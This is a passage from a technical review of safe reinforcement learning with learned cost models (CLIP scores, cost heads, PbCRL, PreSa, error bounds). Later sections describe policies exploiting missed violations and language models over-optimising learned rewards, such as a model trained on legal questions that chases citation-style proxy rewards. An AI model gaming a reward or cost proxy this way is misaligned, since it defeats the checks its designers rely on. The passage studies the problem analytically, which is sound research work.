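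A small network attached to the world model, the cost head, receives the model's internal representation of the current scene and the next eight actions that the policy proposes. It estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each of those eight steps. Unlike the CLIP score, the estimate depends on what the robot is about to do, so the same image can have a low cost with one action and a high cost with another. (Giving the cost head the predicted images of those eight steps as well raised the rate of safe successes on one task only from 48 to 50 per cent.)

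The labels for the cost head came from simulation. For each group of four tasks, the training data consisted of 750 trajectories with a collision and 750 without. *SafeDojo* describes the method as free of hand-crafted safety functions, but it still needed a simulator that could detect collisions to provide these labels. In the terms used earlier, the method learns from safety labels, but with a pretrained video model instead of a network trained from scratch. Adapting it to real robots used only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so no real robot had to collide with anything.

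The cost head's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.97 on held-out imagined scenes of the same kind it would score during policy training. This is much more direct evidence than exists for the CLIP scores, because it tests the predictions against actual collisions in the simulator.

The cost of a whole trajectory is the mean of its 16 highest step probabilities, rather than the usual expected total, and the budget for the average trajectory is 0.2. A trajectory that is certain to be in collision for three steps and has no risk elsewhere has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the budget. The final policy's mean predicted cost on the task examined was 0.101, but according to the paper this doesn't establish that the deployed policy satisfies the original constraint.

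The main measure of success was the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task without touching an obstacle. With obstacles placed as in training, the method with a learned cost scored 53.3 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent for SafeVLA, a constrained method without a learned cost, and 39.0 per cent for the policy before reinforcement learning. When the obstacles stood farther from the target but in the robot's way, the learned-cost method and SafeVLA were almost equal, at 49.6 and 49.5 per cent, while the original policy scored 43.4 per cent.

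Removing the cost head on one task reduced the share of safe successes from 48 to 38 per cent, so the learned cost helped. But the initial value of the multiplier mattered more. On the same task, starting it at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 gave safe success rates of 38, 58 and 26 per cent. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, which left the multiplier little time to adjust from a poor initial value. On real robots, the trained policy safely completed an average of 70 per cent of trials across five tasks. This was the best result of any method tested, although the number of trials was modest.

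The cost head has learned only whether the robot touches something. Its labels don't record how hard the robot hit an object or how closely it missed one. A written rule such as "don't knock the glass over" would need new labels.

### Language models that judge or write the cost

A designer could skip the embeddings and cost heads and ask a language model at each step whether the agent has broken the rule. Lou and colleagues tried this on the layout with the winding path, giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the rule and the text description. Of the methods they compared, using GPT-3.5's answers led to the lowest reward and the most violations. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, and its answers produced a better policy, but comparing embeddings still worked better. Both models are several generations old, so this ranking may not hold for current ones.

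Querying a large model this often also takes a lot of compute. Tetteh and Fleming trained most of their policies for a million steps and, on MetaDrive, queried CLIP only at every fourth step, which is still about 250,000 queries per run. That is practical with CLIP, which only has to encode one image per query, but much less so with a model that generates reasoning for each answer.

Alternatively, a language model could write the cost function once, as a program. Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems from 2024, have language models write code for rewards. For the rule about lava and water, the program would need only a variable that records whether the agent has crossed the water and a line that returns 1 if the agent then touches lava. It would need no similarity threshold, and a person could check it for mistakes before training. However, the program can use only the information the environment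 provides. In a simulator, it could look up the type of each tile, but on a robot with only a camera, it would need a separate way to recognise lava from images.

The accuracy figures for these language-based and image-based costs all come from tests against rules or contacts that a program can check. They don't measure how closely a model's labels would match people's on a requirement such as "don't drive aggressively", which no program can check. A designer could test this by having several people label a sample of steps without seeing the model's labels, then counting the model's missed violations and false alarms separately. The model's errors could be judged against how often the people disagree with one another. Safe RLHF's crowdworkers, for example, agreed on only about two-thirds of their safety judgements, so a model that matched every one of one person's labels could still disagree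 with the next person on about a third of the cases.

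## Putting a learned cost into the policy update

Designers usually replace the true cost in PPO-Lagrangian with the learned cost, $\hat c(s,a)$, whatever evidence they learned it from. The update formulas stay the same. But unlike a true cost function, $\hat c$ can change whenever new labels arrive, and the rest of the algorithm takes time to adjust.

### One round with a learned cost

The table lists the steps of one training round and the places where old predictions can survive.

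| Step | What the algorithm does | What may be out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Runs the current policy and stores states, actions and rewards | Costs computed now, if the model is about to change |
| Label | Sends some of the new behaviour to the evaluators | Nothing |
| Fit | Trains $\hat c$ on all the labels so far | The mix of behaviour, since many labels describe earlier policies |
| Relabel | Computes $\hat c$ again for every stored step | The cost of any step it skips |
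| Update the cost critic | Fits expected future cost to the relabelled data | The critic's estimates for later states |
| Update the policy | Follows the combined advantage $A^R-\lambda A^C$ | The multiplier, and the critic behind $A^C$ |
| Update the multiplier | Compares the mean learned cost with the budget | The past excesses that $\lambda$ has added up |

Relabelling requires another pass through the cost model but no new answers from the evaluators. PPO trains on the latest rollouts and then discards them, so it only needs to compute their costs after the cost model is fitted. Algorithms that reuse old experience, or learn entirely from recordings, have to relabel all of their data. Otherwise the critic may train on a cost of 0.3 for a collision in an old episode and 1 for the same collision in a new one, and learn a value in between.

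Old costs can also move the multiplier $\lambda$ in the wrong direction. Suppose the mean cost of the latest episodes is 22 under the old cost model and 28 under the refitted one. With a budget of 25 and a learning rate of 0.01, $\lambda$ falls by 0.03 under the old costs and rises by 0.03 under the new ones.

After relabelling, the critic and the multiplier still need time to adjust. If the old model gave a collision a cost of 0.3, the critic predicts a total cost of about 0.25 when the collision is 20 steps away. Once the collision's cost rises to 1, the correct prediction is 0.82, and the critic needs more training to reach it. The multiplier $\lambda$ can take even longer. If false alarms have raised $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2, and a better model then estimates the mean cost at 15, $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 per round and takes 15 rounds to return to 0.5.

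Large pretrained models add a delay within each episode when they are not queried at every step. On MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming reused each CLIP score until the next query four steps later, so a car could hit something while its score was still based on the view from three steps earlier. Their code also resets the stored score to 0 when an episode starts, and the first three steps keep that value. A danger score of 0 corresponds to a cosine of −1, so those steps are scored as safer than any real image is likely to be. Querying less often saved time on FormulaOne, where CLIP lengthened training by 20 to 22 per cent with a query at every step and by 6.5 per cent with one at every fourth step.

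### Hard costs, probabilities and ensembles

A classifier outputs the probability that a step is unsafe. Designers can use this probability as the cost, or round it to 0 or 1 as RLSF does. If the probabilities are accurate, their sum over an episode is the expected number of unsafe steps. An episode with 100 steps that each have a 0.4 chance of being unsafe contains 40 unsafe steps on average, but rounding makes its total cost 0.

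Small errors in the probabilities add up too. If the classifier gives each of 950 harmless steps a probability of 0.03, their total is 28.5, which exceeds a budget of 25 even though no violation occurred. Rounding these probabilities to 0 removes that cost. Rounding also suits RLSF because $1-p^*$ isn't the chance of a violation at a given step. In the earlier example of a safe state that occurred in 30 unsafe segments and 70 safe ones, $1-p^*$ is 0.3, although the state is never unsafe.

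Rounding has another drawback when the model keeps learning. A refit that moves a state's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its rounded cost from 0 to 1, and the critic has to relearn the value of every state that leads to it. With probabilities as costs, the same refit changes the cost by only 0.02, so the critic has little to relearn.

A single model also gives little indication of when its predictions are unreliable. Designers can train several models on the same labels from different random starting points and compare their predictions. If three models predict costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for a step, the average is 0.4 and the highest is 0.9. Using the highest protects against a hazard that only one model detects, but it creates false alarms in unfamiliar situations, where the predictions differ most. Similar predictions can still be wrong, since all the models learn the evaluators'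 mistakes.

### Freezing the cost model or fine-tuning it

If the cost model is frozen, the policy trains on a fixed problem and the evaluators don't need to provide more labels. But the policy soon reaches states that the existing labels don't cover. Training the cost model further can correct its predictions in those states, provided the evaluators remain available and the critic can adapt quickly enough to the changing cost.

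PbCRL, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trains the cost model on stored comparisons and labels, then starts training the policy. Every $K$ rounds, it collects labels for a small batch of new trajectories, adds them to the data and retrains the cost model.

It also adjusts the dead zone $\delta$, the extra margin for unsafe trajectories, by comparing the share of trajectories in the new batch with a learned cost above 0 to the share with an unsafe label. If the model predicts 10 per cent and the evaluators find 20 per cent, the model underestimates how often trajectories are unsafe, so $\delta$ should rise. Li and colleagues describe this as gradient descent on the squared difference between the two rates. However, a count of trajectories above 0 doesn't change smoothly, so the step must rely on some approximation. The rates, like the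 labels, can't show how bad the unsafe trajectories are.

To test fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained policies with the pretrained cost model alone. Fine-tuning brought the policies within budget on both tasks. It lowered the mean true cost from 22.70 to 18.50 on Goal, where the budget is 20, and from 37.48 to 34.86 on Push, where the budget is 35. It also reduced reward somewhat (from 24.79 to 23.41 on Goal). The evidence is weaker for Push, because the standard deviations there (5.00 without fine-tuning and 3.13 with it) were larger than the difference between the means. The test also doesn't separate the effect of new labels from that of adjusting $\delta$.

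### Spreading the learned costs apart

A policy can learn to avoid costly trajectories only if the learned costs differ. If every trajectory has a cost of 3, no change to the policy reduces the mean. PbCRL therefore adds a term to its training loss that rewards variance:

$$L_{\text{SNR}}=-\zeta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat C(\tau)\big)}{H}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is a weight and $H$ is the entropy of the preference labels in the batch, which is meant to measure their noise. The justification is a bound on the policy gradient:

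$$\|\nabla J_{\hat c}(\pi)\|^2\le \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat C(\tau)\big)\cdot\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big).$$

When the costs vary little, the gradient must be small. Raising the variance raises the upper bound on the gradient's size, but doesn't necessarily make the gradient larger or improve its direction. For example, doubling every learned cost quadruples the variance but affects the policy the same way as doubling $\lambda$.

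The entropy is also a poor measure of noise. It is highest when the two possible answers are equally common, which should happen if the researchers ordered each pair randomly, even if every answer is correct. $H$ then stays near 0.69 and the term simply rewards variance.

The table shows how the term affected mean reward and mean true cost on Goal, both halfway through training and at the end. The budget on Goal is 20.

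| Weight $\zeta$ | Halfway: reward / cost | End: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1 / 24.8 | 20.7 / 18.4 |
| 0.00001 | 22.5 / 24.5 | 20.6 / 19.2 |
| 0.001 | 22.9 / 18.4 | 23.4 / 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 / 17.9 | 6.5 / 21.9 |

With the weight Li and colleagues chose, 0.001, the policy came within budget sooner than without the term, by halfway through training, and finished with more reward. Its final cost was almost the same, so the term didn't make the final policy safer. At ten times that weight, the reward collapsed. One possible reason is that the variance grows with the square of the costs, while the other parts of the loss grow at most in proportion to them. Unless something limits the network's outputs, the loss has no minimum, and a large enough weight will push the costs apart indefinitely.

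### What the convergence theorem proves

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, PbCRL converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy. The cost model must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier most slowly, and the ratio of each learning rate to the next faster one must shrink to zero. At update $t$, the three rates could be $t^{-0.6}$, $t^{-0.8}$ and $t^{-1}$. By the 100,000th update, the policy's rate would be a tenth of the cost model's, and the multiplier's rate would be a tenth of the policy's. The policy then trains against a cost that has almost stopped changing, and the multiplier changes only after the policy has adapted.

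The optimum is for the *learned* constraint, $J_{\hat c}(\pi)\le 0$. No assumption relates $\hat c$ to the true cost, so the theorem would still hold if the evaluators had swapped every safe label with an unsafe one. The optimum is also only local, meaning that no small change improves the policy. A robot that stays still because every short move brings it closer to a hazard could be at such an optimum.

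The theorem also assumes that the cost model settles near a stable solution, which is a substantial assumption when the loss contains a term that can grow without limit. The proof treats the settled cost as fixed while the policy changes, but during fine-tuning the new labels come from the policy's own trajectories. The proof also has all three parts learning continuously, whereas the algorithm trains the cost model only every $K$ rounds.

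In practice, updating the multiplier less often than the policy can keep it changing more slowly, without a careful schedule for shrinking the learning rates. In Tetteh and Fleming's runs, the multiplier was updated once per round of 20,000 steps, while the policy could take thousands of gradient steps in that round.

### Adding an average score to the multiplier

Designers who have a safety score but don't trust it as a cost may be tempted to let it influence only the multiplier. Tetteh and Fleming tried this with CLIP's danger score. Let $\bar u$ be the score's average over a round, $u_0$ a reference level and $\eta$ the weight of the addition. The update becomes

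$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\big[(J_C-d)+\eta(\bar u-u_0)\big]\Big),$$

where $J_C$ stands for the round's mean true cost. Now suppose the average score is a linear function of that cost, $\bar u=k_0+k_1J_C$. Substituting this into the square bracket and collecting terms gives

$$(1+\eta k_1)(J_C-d'),\qquad d'=\frac{d-\eta(k_0-u_0)}{1+\eta k_1}.$$

As long as $1+\eta k_1$ is positive, this is the ordinary update with a different step size and a different budget, $d'$.

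Take a budget of 25, a weight of 20, a reference level of 0.5 and an average score of $0.4+0.01J_C$. The new budget is $(25+2)/1.2=22.5$, and the step is 1.2 times as large. At a mean cost of 35, the average score is 0.75 and the bracket is $10+20\times0.25=15$, which equals $1.2\times12.5$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the multiplier rises by 0.15 instead of 0.10. The designers could have had the same result without any score by changing the budget and the learning rate. (If an adaptive optimiser such as Adam moves the multiplier, even the change in step size largely disappears, because Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients.)

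A better score would not help, even one from a perfect detector that gives 1 on every unsafe step and 0 on every other. Over 1,000-step episodes, this score averages exactly $J_C/1000$, so the formula applies. With the same weight and reference level, the new budget is $35/1.02$, or about 34.3. The perfect detector loosens the constraint because the share of unsafe steps is far below 0.5. Averaging also discards the order of the steps, so even if a score reliably rises before a collision, the policy can't use its average to learn when to brake.

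In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, the weight was 0.01, and the average score on FormulaOne was 0.624, compared with a reference level of 0.5. If we treat that average as constant, the budget fell by about 0.0012 unsafe steps per episode. They also replayed the multiplier updates from 189 training runs with the score left out, which never changed $\lambda$ by more than 0.00036.

The addition has more effect if the average score isn't a function of mean cost. Two policies could both have a mean cost of 24 while one follows other cars more closely and has a higher score. The multiplier $\lambda$ would then rise more for that policy. But $\lambda$ only sets how strongly the policy avoids the existing cost, so the policy would still incur no cost for following closely.

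Adding the score to the cost of each step would change that. In October, Tetteh and Fleming proved that if the score's expected total is a linear function of expected true cost for every policy, this too only changes the budget. They did not test whether any real score meets this condition. Even if one does, training may differ, because the critic now receives the score at each step and can pass an early warning to the policy.

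### Training a policy without a cost model

Errors in a learned cost can accumulate over a long episode, and the policy update then adds its own. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) propose skipping the cost model and training the policy directly on evaluators' feedback. In their method, PreSa, evaluators say which of two recorded segments does the task better and label each one safe or unsafe.

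PreSa first trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to imitate the recordings. It then scores each segment $\tau$ by how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions:

$$S_\pi(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

For the task preferences, PreSa uses a Bradley-Terry model with these scores in place of total reward. For the safety labels, it uses the probability

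$$P(y\mid\tau)=\sigma\big(y\,[\beta S_\pi(\tau)-z]\big),$$

where $y$ is $1$ for a safe label and $-1$ for an unsafe one, $\beta$ is a scale and $z$ is the average of $\beta S_\pi$ over the recorded segments. If $\beta S_\pi$ is 2 and $z$ is 0.5, a safe label has a probability of 0.82. Training fits the preferences while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average probability of the correct safety label above a threshold $p_{\min}$. This makes safe segments more likely and unsafe ones less likely, without a reward model, a cost critic or new rollouts. It also leaves the designers with no cost function to reuse on another robot.

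The constraint thus limits classification errors on old recordings, not expected cost, so a $p_{\min}$ of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95 per cent of episodes will be safe. Gong and colleagues report costs as multiples of the budget, so anything below 1 counts as safe. Raising $p_{\min}$ from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost from 1.94 to 0.09 on BallRun and from 2.21 to 0.72 on DroneCircle. At 0.85, the cost was far below the budget on BallRun (0.17) but still above it on DroneCircle (1.13).

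Gong and colleagues also prove that the average classification score on the recordings is close to its expected value on new segments from the same source. They conclude that a policy that looks safe in training will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed. This doesn't follow, because the trained policy produces its own segments, which may be quite unlike the recordings.

### Does PreSa beat methods with the true cost?

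In the abstract of their AAMAS 2026 paper, Gong and colleagues claim that PreSa outperforms offline methods that are given the true rewards and costs. In the conclusion, they write that it "matches or surpasses" them. The full version of the paper compares PreSa with two strong such methods. BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories that are safe under the true cost. CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, learns to predict actions from recordings with their rewards and costs. The table gives average reward and cost, with reward rescaled so that tasks are comparable.

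| Tasks | BC-Safe: reward / cost | CDT: reward / cost | PreSa: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (10) | 0.27 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 1.24 | 0.22 / 0.78 |
| Bullet (4) | 0.41 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.29 |
| MetaDrive (3) | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.34 / 0.60 | 0.27 / 0.44 |

(PreSa's costs on the ten Safety Gym tasks actually average 0.89, not the 0.78 that the paper gives.)

The claim has some support on safety, since PreSa stayed within budget on 14 of these 17 tasks, compared with 13 for BC-Safe and 7 for CDT. The claim fails on reward. CDT earned more than PreSa on average in all three groups, and on MetaDrive it earned more on every task while staying within budget. BC-Safe earned more than PreSa in two of the groups, and it was also safer on average on the Safety Gym tasks.

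PreSa's labels may explain some of its caution. A script labeled each segment by comparing its true cost with a budget scaled to the segment's length. With a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, a 200-step segment is allowed 5 unsafe steps, so one with 6 is labeled unsafe even if the rest of the episode is safe. The labels are therefore stricter than the budget that Gong and colleagues use to evaluate the policies.

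They also tested the two-stage approach by learning reward and cost models from feedback and giving them to CDT. This version exceeded the budget on most of the 17 tasks, and they take this as evidence that errors accumulate. But CDT exceeded the budget on eight of the ten Safety Gym tasks even with the true cost, so the learned models can't explain all of the overruns.

In a smaller study, people provided the feedback for two simulated driving tasks and judged the resulting policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 85 per cent of PreSa's trajectories safe, compared with 63 per cent for the two-stage method and 77 per cent for a policy trained only on overall preferences, with no safety labels. Each task had ten trajectories from each of three training runs, so PreSa's lead over the preference-only policy is two or three trajectories per task.

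## How errors in the learned cost weaken the safety guarantee

When constrained training works, it produces a policy whose expected *learned* cost is within budget. Whether the true cost is within budget too depends on where the learned cost is wrong and how often the policy goes there. Both expected costs are sums over the policy's occupancy, so the gap between them has an exact formula:

$$J_C(\pi)=J_{\hat c}(\pi)+\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\big[c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)\big].$$

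If every cost is 0 or 1, each missed violation adds 1 to the sum and each false alarm subtracts 1. Let $M(\pi)$ be the policy's expected number of missed violations and $F(\pi)$ its expected number of false alarms, discounted if the costs are. Then

$$J_C(\pi)=J_{\hat c}(\pi)+M(\pi)-F(\pi).$$

A policy that uses its whole budget $d$ under the learned cost has a true cost of $d+M-F$. Chirra and colleagues' guarantee for RLSF covers the special case where $M$ is zero.

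The formula holds no matter what evidence the designers used to learn the cost. But they can't compute the sum without the true cost, so at best they can bound it.

### Bounding the gap

If the learned cost is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and action, a policy's true and learned discounted costs differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because its discounted occupancies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Yue and colleagues prove a bound of this form for costs inferred from demonstrations. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the true discounted cost can exceed the learned one by as much as 1. A budget that allows 25 unsafe steps, spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, is a discounted cost of about 2.5, so an error of 1 is 40 per cent of the budget.

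For costs of 0 or 1 this bound is almost useless, because one mistake anywhere makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 1 and the bound equal to 100. Designers can't measure the largest error over all states anyway. What they can estimate, from labels they held back from training, is the average error on the labelled data. Call it $\bar\varepsilon$, and let $\omega$ be the largest factor by which the policy's share of time in any state and action exceeds that state and action's share of the labelled data. Then

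$$\big|J_C(\pi)-J_{\hat c}(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\omega\,\bar\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With an average error of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that behaves exactly like the labelled data has a gap of at most 0.1. If a narrow passage appears 20 times as often in the policy's behaviour as in the labelled data, the bound rises to 2. If the policy reaches a state with no labels, $\omega$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the gap.

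Another version stays finite. Let $\Delta$ be the share of its time that the policy would have to spend elsewhere to match the labelled data. If no single error exceeds 1, the gap is at most

$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon+\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\bar\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\Delta=0.02$, the bound is 2.1, of which 2.0 comes from the policy's movement. Halving the error on the labelled data would lower it only to 2.05. PPO limits how far a policy moves in one update, but not its total movement over hundreds of updates.

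### 99.3 per cent accurate and 20 per cent over budget

Bounds describe the worst case, but the gap between the learned and true costs can be large in ordinary cases too. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the budget is 25 and the policy takes 30 unsafe steps. The cost model misses 20 per cent of unsafe steps and flags 0.1 per cent of safe ones. On average, it therefore flags 24 of the 30 unsafe steps and 0.97 of the 970 safe ones, for a learned cost of 24.97. This is just under the budget, so the multiplier starts to fall, although the true cost is 20 per cent over budget.

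This model is about 99.3 per cent accurate, but accuracy is a poor measure here because unsafe steps are rare. A model that marked every step as safe would be 97 per cent accurate.

The calculation works for any pair of error rates. If the model misses a share $m$ of unsafe steps and flags a share $f$ of safe ones, a policy with $U$ unsafe steps in an episode of $T$ steps has a learned cost of $(1-m)U+f(T-U)$. It passes as long as

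$$U\le\frac{d-fT}{1-m-f}.$$

The table gives this limit for a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps.

| Unsafe steps missed | 0.1% of safe steps flagged | 0.5% flagged | 1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.0 | 20.1 | 15.2 |
| 20% | 30.0 | 25.2 | 19.0 |
| 60% | 60.2 | 50.6 | 38.5 |

Because nearly all steps are safe, a small false alarm rate has a large effect. Flagging one safe step in 100 uses up about 10 units of the budget.

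### How training finds the missed violations

The miss rate depends on what the policy does as well as on the model, which the table does not account for. Suppose that four-fifths of the unsafe steps in the labelled data are collisions with fixed obstacles, of which the model misses 10 per cent, and the rest are contacts with moving obstacles, of which it misses 60 per cent. The overall miss rate is then 20 per cent, as in our example.

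Suppose two short cuts each earn an extra reward of 0.6 and involve one unsafe step, which is a collision with a fixed obstacle in the first and contact with a moving obstacle in the second. With a multiplier of 1, the expected penalty is 0.9 for the collision and 0.4 for the contact, so training discourages the first short cut and encourages the second. Over many updates, the policy stops hitting fixed obstacles and touches moving ones more often.

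Once all the policy's violations are of this kind, the miss rate is 60 per cent, although the cost model hasn't changed and is still 99.3 per cent accurate on the original labelled data. The policy can then take 60 unsafe steps per episode. The model flags 24 of them, along with 0.94 safe steps, for a learned cost of 24.94. The policy therefore satisfies the learned constraint even though its true cost is 2.4 times the permitted level. The multiplier doesn't correct this because it depends only on the learned cost.

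*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same problem for learned rewards. Even when a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons it was fitted to, optimisation can concentrate on responses whose reward the model overestimates.

How strongly the policy optimises also matters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A generator initially produces each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent of the time. The learned reward gives true acceptability a weight of 60 per cent and a spurious score a weight of 40 per cent. If the spurious score is 1 for the third output and 0 for the others, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

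Training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\theta}$, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\theta$ is the temperature, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A lower temperature means stronger optimisation. Before training, the average acceptability is 0.74. At a temperature of 0.1 it rises to 0.82, because the generator mostly shifts from the second output to the first. At 0.02 it falls to 0.47, because the generator produces the third output 86 per cent of the time. Someone who tested the learned reward only on the original outputs, or trained only at the higher temperature, would conclude that it worked.

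### Evidence from over-optimised reward models

Most measurements of this effect come from language models and concern rewards, not costs. Researchers usually treat a large reward model as the ground truth, train smaller reward models on its judgements, and track the scores from both as the policy trains. They measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point with *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

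In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a policy of 410 million parameters against learned reward models of 70 and 160 million, and used a judge of 7 billion to provide the true score. After one round of data collection and training, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. They then repeatedly collected new comparisons of the policy's own responses and retrained, and by the fourth round the true score stayed positive even at large divergences. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. But the improvements shrank after three rounds, and none of the methods they tried eliminated over-optimisation.

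Their results also suggest that correcting the reward model can come too late. When each round started from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, a policy that had over-optimised in an early round did not recover, even after training on a newer reward model. Average scores hid part of the problem, because the average learned and true scores came closer together over the rounds while a measure that compares their whole distributions still rose at large divergences in every round.

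Where an error falls in the ranking of responses can matter more than its size. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares learned rewards that reverse the ranking of the best few per cent of responses with ones that reverse the ranking of the worst few per cent. When the best responses are wrongly ranked, performance can look acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point, but it collapses as the policy moves away. A model that ranks the good responses correctly is enough to guide training, even if it misranks the bad ones. The KL divergence is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which kind of error the policy is optimising.

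Errors in a learned cost would be dangerous where behaviour has a high reward and a low learned cost. If the model confuses a bad crash with a worse one but gives both a high cost, the policy will tend to avoid both. But the policy will tailgate if tailgating earns a high reward and the model gives it a low cost.

The most extreme recent case is *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a language model on legal questions and rewarded it for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 evaluations, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The researchers designed the proxy themselves to reward these features, so the result shows how far the two rewards can diverge, but not how often a model fitted to real judgements would fail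 this way.

More labels reduce the problem slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a judge of 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion on them. They found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M_{\text{pairs}},\,K\}},$$

where $M_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their experiments. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. Letting the policy move further than the data support brings no additional gain and risks over-optimisation. Their law limits how much true reward a policy can gain, however, and can't tell designers how many violations it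 will commit.

Training also puts more sustained pressure on a learned reward than on a learned cost. It pushes the policy to increase the learned reward throughout, but once the learned cost is under budget, the multiplier falls and the pressure to reduce the cost further disappears. Training then favours a violation that the learned cost misses only if the violation increases reward, so results on learned rewards may overstate the problem for tasks where unsafe behaviour earns little reward.

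*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* provides the closest evidence on learned costs. Its baseline PPO-BT met the learned limit on the Button task, but its true cost was 27 per cent over budget. The paper calls this a Type II error, in which the learned cost wrongly indicates that the policy satisfies the constraint, and attributes it to learned costs that lack the true costs' heavy tail. The final figures don't show whether the error was present from the start or grew as the policy moved towards states whose cost the model underestimated. Researchers would have to plot the true and learned costs together throughout training to find out. The paper notes that most studies evaluate cost models on prediction accuracy alone.

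### The price of false alarms

False alarms make a policy safer than it needs to be. If they push the learned cost over the budget while the true cost is still under it, the multiplier keeps rising until the policy trades some reward for a lower learned cost. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) note in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when the cost is near the budget, even a small error can move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

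The multiplier also gives a limit on how much reward the false alarms can cost. Assume that the model misses no violations. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true cost and $F^*$ the number of false alarms it would trigger. Training with the learned cost gives a reward of $\hat V$ and a multiplier of $\hat\lambda$. If training finds the exact optimum, then

$$\hat V=\max_\pi\Big[J_R(\pi)-\hat\lambda\big(J_{\hat c}(\pi)-d\big)\Big].$$

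The maximum is at least as large as the value for $\pi^*$, whose learned cost is $J_C(\pi^*)+F^*$. Since $J_C(\pi^*)$ is at most $d$,

$$\hat V\ge J_R(\pi^*)-\hat\lambda\big(J_C(\pi^*)+F^*-d\big)\ge J_R(\pi^*)-\hat\lambda F^*.$$

The policy therefore loses at most $\hat\lambda F^*$ in reward. If the best policy would trigger 10 false alarms and the final multiplier is 0.6, the loss is at most 6. (The first equation requires that the designers can choose among all randomised policies and that at least one of them has a learned cost strictly below the budget. Neural networks satisfy it only approximately.)

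Designers can read $\hat\lambda$ from the training log, but they don't know $F^*$. The bound also doesn't help if false alarms are so common that no useful policy fits the budget, because the multiplier then has no finite value to converge to. Something close to this seems to have happened to RLSF with whole-trajectory labels on the Goal task, where the policy became far too cautious.

Errors are more troublesome when a model makes both kinds, because they cancel in the total. In the middle of the table above, the model misses 20 per cent of unsafe steps and flags 0.5 per cent of safe ones. For a policy with 25 unsafe steps, it misses 5 violations and raises 4.9 false alarms, so the learned cost is 24.9, almost equal to the true cost of 25. A designer who compared the predicted and true totals on a sample of episodes would not notice the errors.

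However, training affects the two errors differently. The policy is penalized for every false alarm but not for missed violations. If small detours avoid the states that trigger false alarms, the policy takes them and frees 4.9 units of its learned budget. At a miss rate of 20 per cent, it can then take about 6 more unsafe steps, which raises the true cost to 31 while the learned cost stays at 24.9.

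The same kind of cancelling occurs between training episodes in some theoretical guarantees. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes a *soft* measure of violation, which adds up expected cost minus budget over all episodes, from a *hard* measure, which ignores any unused budget. With a budget of 25, an episode with an expected cost of 15 offsets one with 35 under the soft measure but not under the hard one. But if the costs come from a flawed model, false alarms can still offset missed violations within an episode under either measure.

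### Errors that add to those of the cost model

Even an exact cost function doesn't ensure a safe policy, and the errors that arise with a true cost still arise with a learned one. Let $\hat J$ be the estimate of the learned cost that the algorithm compares with the budget. The true excess is then a sum of three parts:

$$J_C(\pi)-d=\big[J_C(\pi)-J_{\hat c}(\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\hat c}(\pi)-\hat J\,\big]+\big[\hat J-d\big].$$

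The first bracket is the cost model's error, the second is the error in estimating the policy's learned cost, and the third is how far training has missed its target.

PPO-Lagrangian estimates the expected learned cost from a limited number of rollouts. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 20, the mean of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 3.7, so the estimate could easily be off by 7 in either direction. Unlike the cost model's error, this sampling error shrinks as the number of episodes grows, and standard statistical tests account for it.

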